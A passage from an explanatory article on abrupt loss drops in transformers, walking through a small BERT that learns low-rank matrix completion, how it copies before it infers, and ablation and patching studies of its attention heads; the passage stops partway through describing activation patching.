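# From copying to inference: what attention heads and hidden states show when a transformer's loss suddenly drops

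## What are the plateau and the drop, and which experiment shows them most simply?

At each training step, a neural network produces outputs for a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong those outputs are, and an optimiser shifts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss usually falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. But in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, the loss sometimes falls a little, stays almost flat for thousands of steps, and then makes most of its remaining descent within a short stretch. The flat part is the plateau and the sudden descent is the drop.

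Sudden changes matter to people who want to forecast or regulate AI. As language models grow, their average loss over a large body of text falls predictably, but that average covers many separate abilities, and a single ability can appear abruptly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) described this contrast for policymakers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using ten training runs from different random weights at each of five sizes. On a simple repetition task, models of the same size acquired the ability at widely different steps, and some of the smaller ones never acquired it, so knowing a model's size was not enough to predict when the change would happen. The *International AI Safety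 Report 2026*, written with help from more than 100 independent experts, lists the unpredictable arrival of new capabilities among the technical obstacles to managing risk.

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, gave the same concern as a reason for studying a drop in a setting small enough to analyze in detail. Their model fills in missing numbers in tables. Understanding their work requires some knowledge of how a transformer works.

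### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In text a token is usually a word or a piece of one. The model holds a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token embedding, and another for each place in the sequence, the positional embedding. It starts by adding the two. In the notation of Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, the starting vector for position $t$, which holds token $x_t$, is

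$$e_t = W_e[:, x_t] + W_p[:, t],$$

where $W_e$ and $W_p$ are the two tables of learned vectors. Without the second term the model would have no access to the order of the tokens.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part is attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. An attention head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of each position $j$. It divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, because long vectors tend to give large dot products. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

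$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}.$$

Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. For all positions at once, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

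The full table of weights $\alpha_{ij}$ is the head's attention map. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs.

The second part of a layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function in between. The MLP processes each position separately, using the same weights. Both parts of the layer add their results to the vector already at that position. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, and the model computes its output from the hidden states after the last layer.

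Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. A transformer could therefore copy its input position by position without any contribution from its attention heads, but it needs them to work out a missing item from the items around it.

### Filling gaps in sentences and in tables

Most current language models learn by predicting the next token, and their attention heads use only the current and earlier positions. BERT, a language model from Google, instead learns by predicting masked tokens, and its heads can use the text on both sides of each one. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) chose 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced most of these with a special mask token, and trained the model to recover the originals. The loss covered only the chosen tokens, so reproducing the rest of the passage did not lower it.

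Gopalani, Lubana and Hu kept this kind of model and exchanged the sentence for a table. In their conference slides Gopalani and colleagues illustrate the task with a 3 by 3 example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? & 3 \\ 1 & -2 & ? \\ -2 & 4 & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

Any numbers at all could go in the gaps unless the table has some known structure. Here the structure is low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows from which one can build all the others, and this matrix has rank 1, so every row is a multiple of a single row. The first two rows both begin with 1. The multiple that links them is therefore 1, and they must be the same row. The second row supplies the −2 missing from the first, the first supplies the 3 missing from the second, and both read (1, −2, 3). The third row begins with −2, so it is −2 times that row. Its middle entry should be −2 × −2 = 4, which matches the 4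 already there, and its last entry is −2 × 3 = −6. (One panel of the slides prints 6 in that corner, which is a slip.)

Mathematicians know this as low-rank matrix completion. If $\Omega$ is the set of observed entries of a matrix $X$, the problem is to find the matrix of lowest rank that agrees with $X$ on all of them:

$$\min_Z \ \text{rank}(Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z_{ij} = X_{ij} \ \text{ for all } (i,j) \in \Omega.$$

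A transformer receives such a table as a single sequence of tokens, row by row, with the mask token in each gap. The 3 by 3 example becomes nine tokens, three of them masked.

### The matrix experiment

The experiment itself uses 7 by 7 matrices of rank 2, in which every row is a weighted sum of two underlying rows. To make one, Gopalani and colleagues draw two 7 by 2 matrices, $U$ and $V$, with every number uniform between −1 and 1, and multiply them:

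$$X = UV^\top, \qquad X_{ij} = U_{i1}V_{j1} + U_{i2}V_{j2}.$$

They then mask each entry with probability 0.3, which leaves about 34 observed and 15 masked on average. A 7 by 7 matrix of rank 2 has only 24 degrees of freedom, so the observed entries are usually enough to determine the rest. But if a row keeps only one observed entry, that entry is not enough to determine how the row combines the two underlying rows, and even a perfect solver would have to guess the row's masked entries.

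Gopalani and colleagues round each entry to two decimals and give every value from −10 to 10, in steps of 0.01, its own arbitrary token ID. Entries of these matrices always lie between −2 and 2, so training uses only about a fifth of that vocabulary. Nothing in the input marks 0.44 as a neighbour of 0.45. The sequence also has no markers for the ends of rows, so the model must learn from the data alone that position 8 is directly below position 1.

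The model is a small BERT with four layers of eight attention heads, and each head has an attention map of 49 by 49 weights. It trains for 50,000 steps, each on 256 newly generated matrices. The optimiser is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the size of the correction for each weight. The learning rate is fixed at $10^{-4}$ with no warm-up period, and there is no weight decay, which would steadily pull the weights towards zero. The loss drops suddenly at about step 15,000 and is about 0.004 by the end of training. As Gopalani and colleagues point out in their abstract, the drop comes without any change in the training procedure, so it can't be due to a change in the learning rate, which can cause a sudden drop by itself.

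Most of what they report about the inside of the model comes from comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular steps. Their pre-drop model is from step 4,000 (11,000 steps before the drop), and their post-drop model is from step 50,000 (35,000 steps after it). A difference between the two may therefore have arisen before or after the drop rather than during it.

### Three losses

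The model outputs a number $\hat X_{ij}$ for every entry of the matrix, observed or masked, and the training loss is the mean squared error over all of them. With $n = 7$,

$$L = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} (X_{ij} - \hat X_{ij})^2.$$

Gopalani and colleagues also track the error on the two kinds of entry separately. Let $E_{ij} = X_{ij} - \hat X_{ij}$ be the error at a single entry, and let $\Omega^c$ be the set of masked positions. Then

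$$L_{obs} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{\Omega} E_{ij}^2, \qquad L_{mask} = \frac{1}{|\Omega^c|}\sum_{\Omega^c} E_{ij}^2.$$

The total loss $L$ is the average of $L_{obs}$ and $L_{mask}$, weighted by the number of entries of each kind, so it is roughly $0.7\,L_{obs} + 0.3\,L_{mask}$.

To estimate the height of the plateau, suppose a model reproduces the observed entries perfectly but cannot combine them to infer anything. Its best guess for a masked entry is 0, the average value of an entry, since positive and negative values are equally likely. The expected squared error of that guess is the variance of $X_{ij}$. A number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3, a product of two such numbers has a mean square of 1/9, and $X_{ij}$ is the sum of two such products, so $L_{mask}$ is 2/9, or about 0.222. The total loss is then 0.3 × 0.222, or about 0.067. The measured plateau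 is at about this level because the model, before the drop, more or less copies the observed entries and predicts 0 for the masked ones. The final loss of 0.004 is about seventeen times lower.

Scoring all the entries is a substantial change from BERT's original training. The model can get about 70% of the scored entries right by copying its input, so copying is well worth learning early. Under BERT's original objective, copying does almost nothing to reduce the loss. A copying phase in the matrix experiment is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a language model trained with that objective would have one.

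The drop does not depend on the exact settings. Gopalani and colleagues found it again when they drew the numbers in $U$ and $V$ from a normal distribution, with a final loss of about 0.0056. A model with twelve layers and only one head in each reached about the same loss as the original. Going from four layers to six made the drop come earlier, and adding more layers made little difference. Width mattered more, though, as hidden states of 64 numbers were too small for accurate completion, and 128 still gave worse results than larger sizes. With a larger model on 10 by 10 matrices, the timing of the drop changed with the rank, and the final loss rose roughly tenfold with each increase in rank from 1 to 3. At rank 4 the model did not reach a low error.

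*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) shows that plateaus also occur in a smaller transformer, which has one layer and one attention head and learns to add neighbouring numbers in a list. That model is simpler, but the loss in the matrix experiment is easier to interpret because it splits cleanly into a part that copying can remove and a part that only inference can. The matrix experiment is also close to the way BERT learned language.

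### How this differs from grokking

Grokking is a better-known kind of late, sudden improvement, and it is easy to confuse with the drop. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, also trained small transformers to fill in tables, but each model worked on only one table. In their main example, the table lists the results of division modulo 97. They trained the model on half of the entries and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 steps, the model had memorised the training entries and answered them almost perfectly. It took much longer to learn the rule behind them. Its answers on the test entries barely improved in the first 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become as accurate.

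Memorising matrices does not help the model in the matrix experiment, because each new matrix has a different $U$ and a different $V$. Every step brings 256 new matrices, 12.8 million over the whole run, and the gaps are part of the input. The training loss also serves as a test score, because it is computed on matrices the model has not seen before. Gopalani and Hu, who also used fresh data at every step, note that training and test losses then essentially coincide. They too distinguish this setting from grokking, which they treat as a phenomenon of fixed datasets.

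In the matrix experiment the training loss itself is stuck during the plateau, whereas a grokking model already has a low training loss and lags only on unseen data. This difference began to fade in Power and colleagues' own runs, where the training and validation curves stayed closer together as the dataset grew. The matrix model has an unlimited supply of new examples, all of the same kind, and still needs about 15,000 steps before it can use the entries it is shown to work out the missing ones. An account of grokking in which a general solution replaces a memorised one therefore cannot, as it stands, explain the drop.

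## What does the model output before and after the drop?

In their slides, Gopalani and colleagues illustrate the change with the 3 by 3 example. The matrix on the left is the output during the plateau, and the one on the right is the output after the drop:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 3 \\ 1 & -2 & 0 \\ -2 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 3 \\ 1 & -2 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 & -6 \end{pmatrix}$$

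The six observed entries are the same in both, and the three gaps go from 0 to the right answers. (The picture is idealised: the real model works on 7 by 7 matrices and is never exactly right.)

The loss curves also suggest that the model copies observed entries and predicts zero for masked ones, since the error on observed entries is already low during the plateau while the error on masked entries stays high. But they don't prove it. The model could instead reconstruct each observed entry from the rest of its row and column, and many bad guesses other than zero would also give a high error on masked entries.

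### The token-replacement test

Gopalani and colleagues therefore tampered with the input. They took a rank-2 matrix with the usual random gaps and put the token for an ordinary number, such as 0.44, into every gap in place of the mask token. Then they measured how far the model's outputs in the gaps were from that number. If $m$ is the inserted number, the error is

$$L'_{mask} = \frac{1}{|\Omega^c|}\sum_{\Omega^c} (\hat X_{ij} - m)^2.$$

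The true value of the entry plays no part in this formula. A model that copies will score close to zero for any $m$.

They ran the test with 0.44 and with −0.24. They also ran it with the mask token left in place and $m$ set to 0, to check that the model outputs 0 there. They repeated all of these tests on random matrices, with 49 entries drawn independently between −1 and 1. Such a matrix has no low-rank structure, so its other entries contain no information about a missing one.

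The table gives their results as mean squared errors over 512 matrices, in units of 0.0001. The number before each slash is the error in the gaps, and the number after it is the error on the observed entries.

| Step | Matrices | Mask token left in (target 0) | 0.44 in the gaps | −0.24 in the gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Rank 2 | 14 / 9.3 | 7.6 / 10 | 6.7 / 9.6 |
| 1,000 | Random | 15 / 8.3 | 7.8 / 10 | 6.8 / 9.6 |
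| 4,000 | Rank 2 | 3.0 / 3.3 | 4.0 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 2.7 |
| 4,000 | Random | 2.8 / 3.5 | 3.7 / 3.0 | 3.6 / 2.8 |
| 14,000 | Rank 2 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.18 / 0.49 | 0.05 / 0.67 |
| 14,000 | Random | 0.11 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.85 | 0.04 / 1.1 |

The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error on the same scale as the entries. At step 4,000, when the gaps are filled with 0.44, this error is 0.02, so the model typically outputs a value between 0.42 and 0.46. By step 14,000 the error is about 0.004, which is less than the difference between the values of two neighbouring tokens.

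The model reproduces observed entries about as well in the random matrices as in rank-2 matrices. This rules out reconstruction from neighbouring entries, which would work badly on the random matrices.

The inserted numbers show that the output at a position follows the token there, even when the token clashes with everything around it. This doesn't establish that the model can only copy, because a gap containing 0.44 looks like any other observed entry, and a model that can fill gaps would have reason to copy it too. The column where the mask token stays in gives better evidence. If the model were filling the gaps correctly, the mean square of its outputs there would be about 0.222, as it is for the true entries, but at step 4,000 it is 0.0003.

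At step 14,000, about 1,000 steps before the drop, it is 0.000016. Outputs that small could reduce the masked error by at most 2%, even if they were all in the right direction. So if the model is already developing the mechanism for inference at that point, the mechanism has almost no effect on the output.

Copying keeps improving throughout the plateau. Between steps 1,000 and 14,000, the error on observed entries of rank-2 matrices falls from 0.00093 to 0.000034. This barely changes the total loss, because even at step 1,000 the observed entries contribute only about 1% of it.

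### The height of the plateau

The measured errors agree with those expected of a model that copies the observed entries and outputs 0 for the masked ones. Such a model should have an error of 0.222 on the masked entries and 0.067 in total. On 256 matrices at step 4,000, Gopalani and colleagues measured a masked error of 0.2236 and an observed error of 0.00034, which together give a total of 0.067. The difference between 0.2236 and 0.222 is within sampling variation, since an average over some 3,800 masked entries varies by at least 0.005 from one sample to the next.

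Outputting a constant $c$ in every gap gives a masked error of $0.222 + c^2$, which is lowest when $c = 0$. With $c = 0.44$, for example, the error would be about 0.416. Copying and outputting 0 are the same operation, because the model has learned one number for each token, and the number for the mask token is 0.

### After the drop

By step 50,000 the masked error has fallen to 0.0128 and the observed error is 0.000092, for a total of about 0.004. The model still copies the observed entries, typically to within 0.01. The copies are slightly less exact than at step 14,000, but the difference barely affects the total.

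The model's predictions for masked entries are much less accurate. Their typical error is about 0.11, compared with a typical entry size of 0.47. Some of this error is unavoidable, because about 2% of masked entries are in a row or column with at most one observed entry. Guessing 0 for all of these would add about 0.005 to the mean squared error on masked entries, so they could explain a third of it. The share may be higher, because other patterns of gaps can also leave an entry undetermined. The model still has a lower error than nuclear norm minimisation, a standard method for completing matrices.

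The ability also carries over to matrices unlike those in training, so the model has learned something more general than the statistics of its training data. Gopalani and colleagues tested it on rank-2 matrices built from normally distributed numbers (variance 0.25) and from numbers with a Laplace distribution (scale 0.25), which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The total losses were about 0.004 and 0.002, which they describe as similar to the loss on the training distribution. But entries in these matrices are smaller on average, so guessing 0 also gives a lower loss, about 0.038 for the normal case and 0.009 for the Laplace case. The model therefore improves on that guess by a factor of about nine in the normal case and about five in the Laplace case, compared with seventeen on the matrices it trained on.

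### How rank, size and depth affect the drop

The rank of the matrices affects the height of the plateau, the timing of the drop and the final loss. Each extra unit of rank adds another product to every entry, which increases the variance by 1/9 and raises the expected plateau by about 0.033. For the 10 by 10 matrices, Gopalani and colleagues used a model with twelve layers and twelve heads per layer, and its final losses were roughly $2 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^r$ for rank $r$. The table lists these losses alongside the number of degrees of freedom in a 10 by 10 matrix of rank $r$, which is $r(20 - r)$.

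| Rank | Degrees of freedom | Plateau if the model outputs 0 in the gaps | Approximate final loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 | 0.033 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.067 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 51 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.133 | 0.02 (extrapolated) |

With 30% of the entries masked, the model sees about 70 entries of each matrix. That is ample for a rank-1 matrix, but a rank-4 matrix has 64 degrees of freedom, only slightly fewer than the number of visible entries, and many masks will leave some entries undetermined. At least part of the failure at rank 4 therefore comes from the problem itself and would affect any method.

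The same reasoning may explain why this model reached 0.0002 at rank 2, while the original model reached only 0.004 on 7 by 7 matrices. The larger matrices have about 70 observed entries for 36 degrees of freedom, and the smaller ones have about 34 for 24. Extra layers are a less likely explanation, because a twelve-layer model trained on the 7 by 7 matrices did only slightly better than the four-layer one.

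The evidence that depth affects timing is weak. Gopalani and colleagues plot only one curve for each depth, and the timing can vary widely between models of the same size, as it did in the repeated Pythia runs. The loss could therefore have dropped earlier with six layers than with four partly by chance.

The evidence on matrix size comes from one run on a mixture of 5 by 5, 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 matrices, all of rank 1. At each step the model trained on 256 matrices of one randomly chosen size, and Gopalani and colleagues tracked its error on each size separately. Mixing sizes makes the problem harder because the same position in the sequence corresponds to different matrix entries. Position 8 is the first entry of the second row in a 7 by 7 matrix, the third entry of that row in a 5 by 5 matrix, and the eighth entry of the first row in a 9 by 9 matrix. The model also uses the same weights for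 all three sizes, so progress on one can help or hinder another. Such a run can show the order in which a model learns the sizes, but not how long it would take to learn each one alone.

### Why copying comes before the drop here

The matrix experiment makes copying worthwhile and easy. The loss includes observed entries, so a model that outputs 0 everywhere has a total loss of about 0.222, and copying alone reduces this to 0.067. Learning to copy removes more than twice as much loss as the sudden drop does.

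The other feature is that the model outputs its answer for each entry at the position where that entry came in, so copying doesn't require moving information between positions. Gopalani and colleagues point out that learning accurate token embeddings and a way to read them out is enough. The model can learn the number for each of the about 400 tokens in use without any information about rows and columns.

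For a second version of the task, Gopalani and colleagues trained a small GPT, a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, with two layers of two attention heads each. Each training sequence contains the matrix with missing entries, then a separator token, then the complete matrix. To copy an observed entry, the model has to retrieve it from 49 positions back, which only attention can do.

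This model's loss also drops suddenly, but here the drop occurs when the model learns to copy. At step 200, before the drop, the second-layer heads attend to the separator from every position in the output. By step 600, heads in the first layer attend to the matching positions in the input, and the model copies the observed entries. It never predicted the missing entries as well as BERT, although Gopalani and colleagues expect that changes to the training would fix this.

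The comparison is imperfect because the GPT model is smaller and its loss depends on the probability it gives to the exact token, so an answer of 0.45 earns no credit for being close to 0.44. The published GPT curves also stop at 1,000 steps, while BERT needed about 15,000 before it could infer anything, so GPT's loss on the missing entries could still drop later. Both models learned to copy before they could infer, but BERT copies during the plateau and GPT only after its drop. The obvious reason is that GPT has to move information between positions to copy. A sudden drop alone therefore doesn't show that a model has gone from copying to inference.

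Gopalani and Hu found the same when copying was the whole task. They trained a small next-token model to repeat a list of 16 numbers after a separator, and it too learned this abruptly, though after a very short plateau. During longer plateaus, what a model could do depended on the task. A model adding numbers of up to four digits got the leading digit of the sum right, which is always 0 or 1. A model rearranging a list according to a given permutation produced the right numbers in the wrong order, so in that task a kind of copying comes before the drop.

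## What changes in the attention heads, and do the heads cause the answers?

In the BERT model, a masked position starts with the embedding of the mask token plus its own positional embedding. Neither depends on the matrix, so information about the missing number can reach that position only through attention. The drop in loss should therefore come with a change in the attention heads. Gopalani and colleagues looked for this change by comparing the heads' attention maps at steps 4,000 and 50,000.

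### Where a useful head would look

A little algebra shows which entries matter. Take any three rows and any three columns of a rank-2 matrix. The nine entries where they cross form a 3 by 3 matrix with determinant zero, so eight of them usually determine the ninth. If $X_{ij}$ is missing, and $a$, $b$ are two other rows and $c$, $d$ two other columns, then

$$X_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} X_{ic} & X_{id} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} X_{ac} & X_{ad} \\ X_{bc} & X_{bd} \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} X_{aj} \\ X_{bj} \end{pmatrix},$$

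provided that the middle matrix has an inverse. The formula uses two entries from the missing entry's own row, two from its own column, and the four entries where the other rows and columns cross.

A head that attends along rows and a head that attends along columns can fetch the first four directly. The other four take two steps. For example, position $(i,c)$ can collect information from the rest of column $c$ in one layer, and position $(i,j)$ can collect it from $(i,c)$ in a later layer. Some attention to rows and columns would be unsurprising in any transformer that solves the task, but none of this shows that the model uses the formula.

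### The maps before and after the drop

Gopalani and colleagues averaged each map over many matrices and random masks. They could not relate the maps from step 4,000 to the layout of the matrix. In their slides, they note that there is "no clear interpretation" of how the heads combine different elements of the input.

At step 50,000 many of the maps have an obvious geometry. Gopalani and colleagues label each head by its layer and its number within the layer, and they describe three patterns:

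- Row heads, such as (2, 1), attend to the row that contains the current position. Since each row takes up seven consecutive positions, the map shows seven square blocks along its diagonal.
- Column heads, such as (2, 2), attend to the current position's column. Entries in the same column are seven positions apart, so the map shows parallel diagonal stripes.
- Identity heads, such as (4, 3), attend to the current position itself, which gives a single diagonal line. These are in the last layer.

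Position 10, for instance, is the third entry of the second row. At this position, a row head attends to positions 8 to 14, a column head attends to positions 3, 10, 17, 24, 31, 38 and 45, and an identity head attends to position 10.

Eleven of the 32 heads fit none of these descriptions: six of the eight in layer 1, and (3, 3), (4, 2), (4, 5), (4, 6) and (4, 7). Gopalani and colleagues sorted the heads by inspection and give no numerical cut-off, so they could have classified a borderline head differently. The model with twelve layers and one head per layer developed similar patterns, so the patterns are not unique to this architecture.

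### Fixing the mask

Averaging over random masks hides anything that depends on which entries are missing. Suppose a head attends to the observed entries in a column and skips the masked ones. Each entry is masked in about 30% of samples, so all seven entries of the column look alike in the average, and the head appears to attend to the whole column.

Gopalani and colleagues therefore applied one mask to many different matrices and averaged only over those, a method they call structured masking. Their masks include rows with only one observed entry, which makes it easy to see whether a head attends preferentially to observed entries. They sorted the heads again using this method.

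| Name | Heads | Attention under a fixed mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masked-row | (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 8) | Active mainly in heavily masked rows, where they attend to the one observed entry |
| Observed-copy | (4, 3), (4, 4) | Each position attends to itself, except in heavily masked rows, where the one observed entry gets the most weight |
| Mask-ignoring | (2, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4), (2, 6), (3, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3), (3, 5), (3, 6) | Mostly column patterns that skip the masked entries; (3, 1) and (3, 6) attend only to the observed entry of each heavily masked row |
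| Longest-contiguous-column | (2, 5), (2, 7), (2, 8) | Every row attends to the column with the longest unbroken run of observed entries |
| Input-processing | (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 5), (1, 6), (1, 7), (1, 8) | Mostly the middle row and a few other entries, whatever the matrix or mask |

The five groups contain 23 heads. The other nine have no role in this scheme.

Head (2, 1) looked like a plain row head in the first set of maps, but under a fixed mask its attention turns out to depend on what is visible in the row. Head (3, 3) was one of the eleven heads without a recognisable pattern, but under a fixed mask it is a mask-ignoring head. So the lack of a pattern in an averaged map is not good evidence that a head does nothing systematic. The same caution applies to the pre-drop maps, although there is other evidence that the heads contribute little before the drop.

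The masks are also unusual because they include rows with exactly one visible entry. When 30% of entries are masked at random, only about one row in 280 is like this. No method can fill in the rest of such a row, so these maps partly show how the masked-row heads behave when the task is impossible. They could behave differently in ordinary rows, which have four or five visible entries.

The evidence is weakest for the contiguous-column heads. They attended to the sixth column with one mask and the second with another, each time the column with the longest unbroken run of observed entries. But row order doesn't affect a matrix's rank, so five adjacent observed entries in a column are no more useful for completing the matrix than five scattered ones. Two masks are also little evidence for contiguity over a simpler rule, such as attending to the column with the most observed entries.

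### Pattern, need and role

These maps show that certain heads have certain attention patterns, but not whether the output needs those heads. Testing that requires changing a head and measuring what happens to the answers. Understanding the head's role is harder still, because it requires knowing what information the head passes on and what later layers do with it.

A head can have a clear attention pattern and almost no effect on the model's answers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that predicts one column of a data table from the others. On a task where the answer was $a \cdot b + c$, two heads in the model's first layer concentrated their attention to the same degree. Disabling one had the largest effect of any head in the model, but disabling the other had almost none.

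Gopalani and colleagues ran several interventions on the matrix model. The table gives the mean squared error over 256 matrices for each intervention that affects the whole model at once.

| Model | Intervention | Observed error | Masked error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-drop | None | 0.00034 | 0.2236 |
| Pre-drop | Uniform ablation of all heads | 0.00032 | 0.2236 |
| Pre-drop | Attention weights from the post-drop model | 0.005 | 0.2246 |
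| Post-drop | None | 0.000092 | 0.0128 |
| Post-drop | Uniform ablation of all heads | 0.0037 | 0.2183 |
| Post-drop | Attention weights from the pre-drop model | 0.00095 | Not reported |
| Post-drop | Shuffled positional embeddings | 0.00024 | 0.5687 |

### Uniform ablation

Ablating a component means disabling it to see how this affects the output. Uniform ablation sets every weight in a head's attention map to 1/49, so the head can no longer select which positions to draw from. It still produces an output, but that output is the plain average of the value vectors at all 49 positions and is the same at every position.

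Gopalani and colleagues took the method from *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to the original BERT language model. Disabling some of BERT's heads improved its scores on language tasks by up to 3.2 percentage points, so training does not guarantee that every head is useful.

Before the drop, making attention uniform in all 32 heads has no measurable effect on the masked error and very slightly lowers the observed error. The masked error is not very informative here, because the model is already doing no better than guessing 0, so the ablation has no inference ability to remove. The observed error is more informative, because it suggests that copying does not depend on where the heads attend. But if the pre-drop heads already spread their attention fairly evenly, changing the weights to 1/49 would be a small intervention and would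 have little effect whether or not the heads mattered.

After the drop, the same procedure raises the masked error from 0.0128 to 0.2183, about the level of the plateau, and the model loses its ability to infer. A masked position can get information about the matrix only through attention, so the heads as a whole had to be necessary. The ablation shows that they must also be selective, because an average over all positions cannot replace them.

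The error on observed entries also rises, from 0.000092 to 0.0037. This is a fortyfold increase, compared with a seventeenfold increase for masked entries, so attention still has some effect on observed entries after the drop. But the model still copies them fairly closely. The typical error rises from 0.01 to 0.06, while a typical entry has a size of 0.47. Gopalani and colleagues conclude that the heads matter much more for masked entries, which is right in absolute terms.

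A general weakness of ablation is that it mixes two effects, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component was carrying. Spoofing happens when the replacement value misleads later layers, either because it resembles the value for a different input or because it conflicts with the other values they receive. To estimate how much spoofing matters, Li and Janson replaced components of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with whichever constant did the least harm. This deletes as much information as setting the component to zero, but for the median component it caused only 11% of the damage that zeroing did, and 33% of the damage from using the component's average value. Spoofing therefore caused most of the damage that the usual methods measured.

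Li and Janson did not test uniform ablation, and Gopalani and colleagues acknowledge that it could push the hidden states outside their usual range. But spoofing probably explains little of the result on the matrix model. Spoofing would tend to make the model output wrong numbers far from 0, which would push the masked error well above the 0.222 that comes from guessing 0. The measured error was 0.2183, about what we would expect if the masked positions had only lost their information.

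Ablation code can also disable the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was meant to disable single heads in GPT-2 small. The code acted after the layer had mixed the outputs of its heads, so each supposed ablation removed part of every head's output. The resulting importance scores barely correlated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Changing the attention weights, as Gopalani and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it acts before the layer mixes the heads.

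Ablating every head at once also cannot show which ones help. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, applied the same uniform ablation to small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fit two rules, one that only counts brackets and one that also checks whether they nest properly. Models with heads whose attention tracked nesting errors were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. Ablating one type of these heads made the models follow the nesting rule less closely, but ablating another type made them follow it more closely, even though both types' attention patterns predicted the rule equally well.

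Li and colleagues also found that the ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even where it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. This is less of a concern for the matrix model before the drop, because its outputs contain no hidden inference ability that the heads might be supporting.

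### Transplanting attention weights

A weight transplant copies one component's weights from one checkpoint of a model into another. Gopalani and colleagues copied the query, key and value weights from the post-drop model into the pre-drop model at step 4,000 and left everything else unchanged.

The masked error stayed near the plateau level, at 0.2246. This partly fills the gap left by uniform ablation, because the transplanted heads certainly differ from the ones they replaced. Gopalani and colleagues take it as further evidence that attention has little effect on the output before the drop. But the observed error rose about fifteenfold, from 0.00034 to 0.005, a typical error of 0.07. What the attention layers produce therefore affects the rest of the pre-drop model.

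Transplanting the attention weights did not end the plateau, which suggests that the early model lacked more than the right attention weights. The transplanted weights are probably of no use without the parts they developed alongside. A head finds the entries in its column by comparing queries and keys computed from the positional embeddings, and at step 4,000 those embeddings do not yet group positions by column. The transplant also left out the matrix that carries the heads' outputs back into the hidden states, so the later layers received the new outputs through old weights, and the MLPs had never learned to use them. In language models, *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) transplanted a single mature head together with its output weights, and the early model recovered 35 to 68% of the eventual improvement on one task.

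Gopalani and colleagues also made the reverse swap, putting the pre-drop attention weights into the post-drop model. The observed error rose about tenfold, but only to 0.00095. They do not report the masked error, which would be more informative because it would show whether the pre-drop heads are any more useful than uniform attention to a model that is otherwise ready to infer.

### Shuffling the positions

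In another test, Gopalani and colleagues randomly shuffled the positional embeddings of the post-drop model, so that the embedding for one position in the matrix now marked another. The model still copied observed entries almost as well as before, with an error of 0.00024. But its error on masked entries rose to 0.5687, more than twice what it would get by guessing 0 everywhere.

With uniform attention, the model's error rose to about that of guessing 0. With shuffled positions, the model gives large wrong answers, and its error is higher than the roughly 0.444 that would come from drawing numbers at random from the same distribution as the entries. The model apparently still infers, but from entries that are in the wrong places.

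Permuting the positional embeddings has the same effect as scrambling the entries of the matrix, because the embeddings are the only information this kind of transformer has about order. A scrambled rank-2 matrix generally no longer has rank 2, and its visible entries don't determine the missing ones, so even a perfect solver would fail on it. The shuffle confirms that the post-drop model relies on the arrangement of the entries to fill gaps and doesn't need it to copy, but it doesn't show which heads use the arrangement or how.

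### Patching X into −X

Gopalani and colleagues regard activation patching as a more principled test than uniform ablation. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs and replaces an internal value from one run with the corresponding value from the other. The model itself produces the replacement value, so it should not disrupt the later layers as an artificial value might.

They chose a matrix $X$ and its negative, $-X$, with the same mask. This is a neat pair. Both matrices have rank 2, both are equally likely in training, and the right answers for one are the negatives of the right answers for the other. The procedure has two steps:

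1. Run the post-drop model on $X$ and store the output of every attention head in every layer. These are the weighted sums of value vectors, before the layer mixes the heads.
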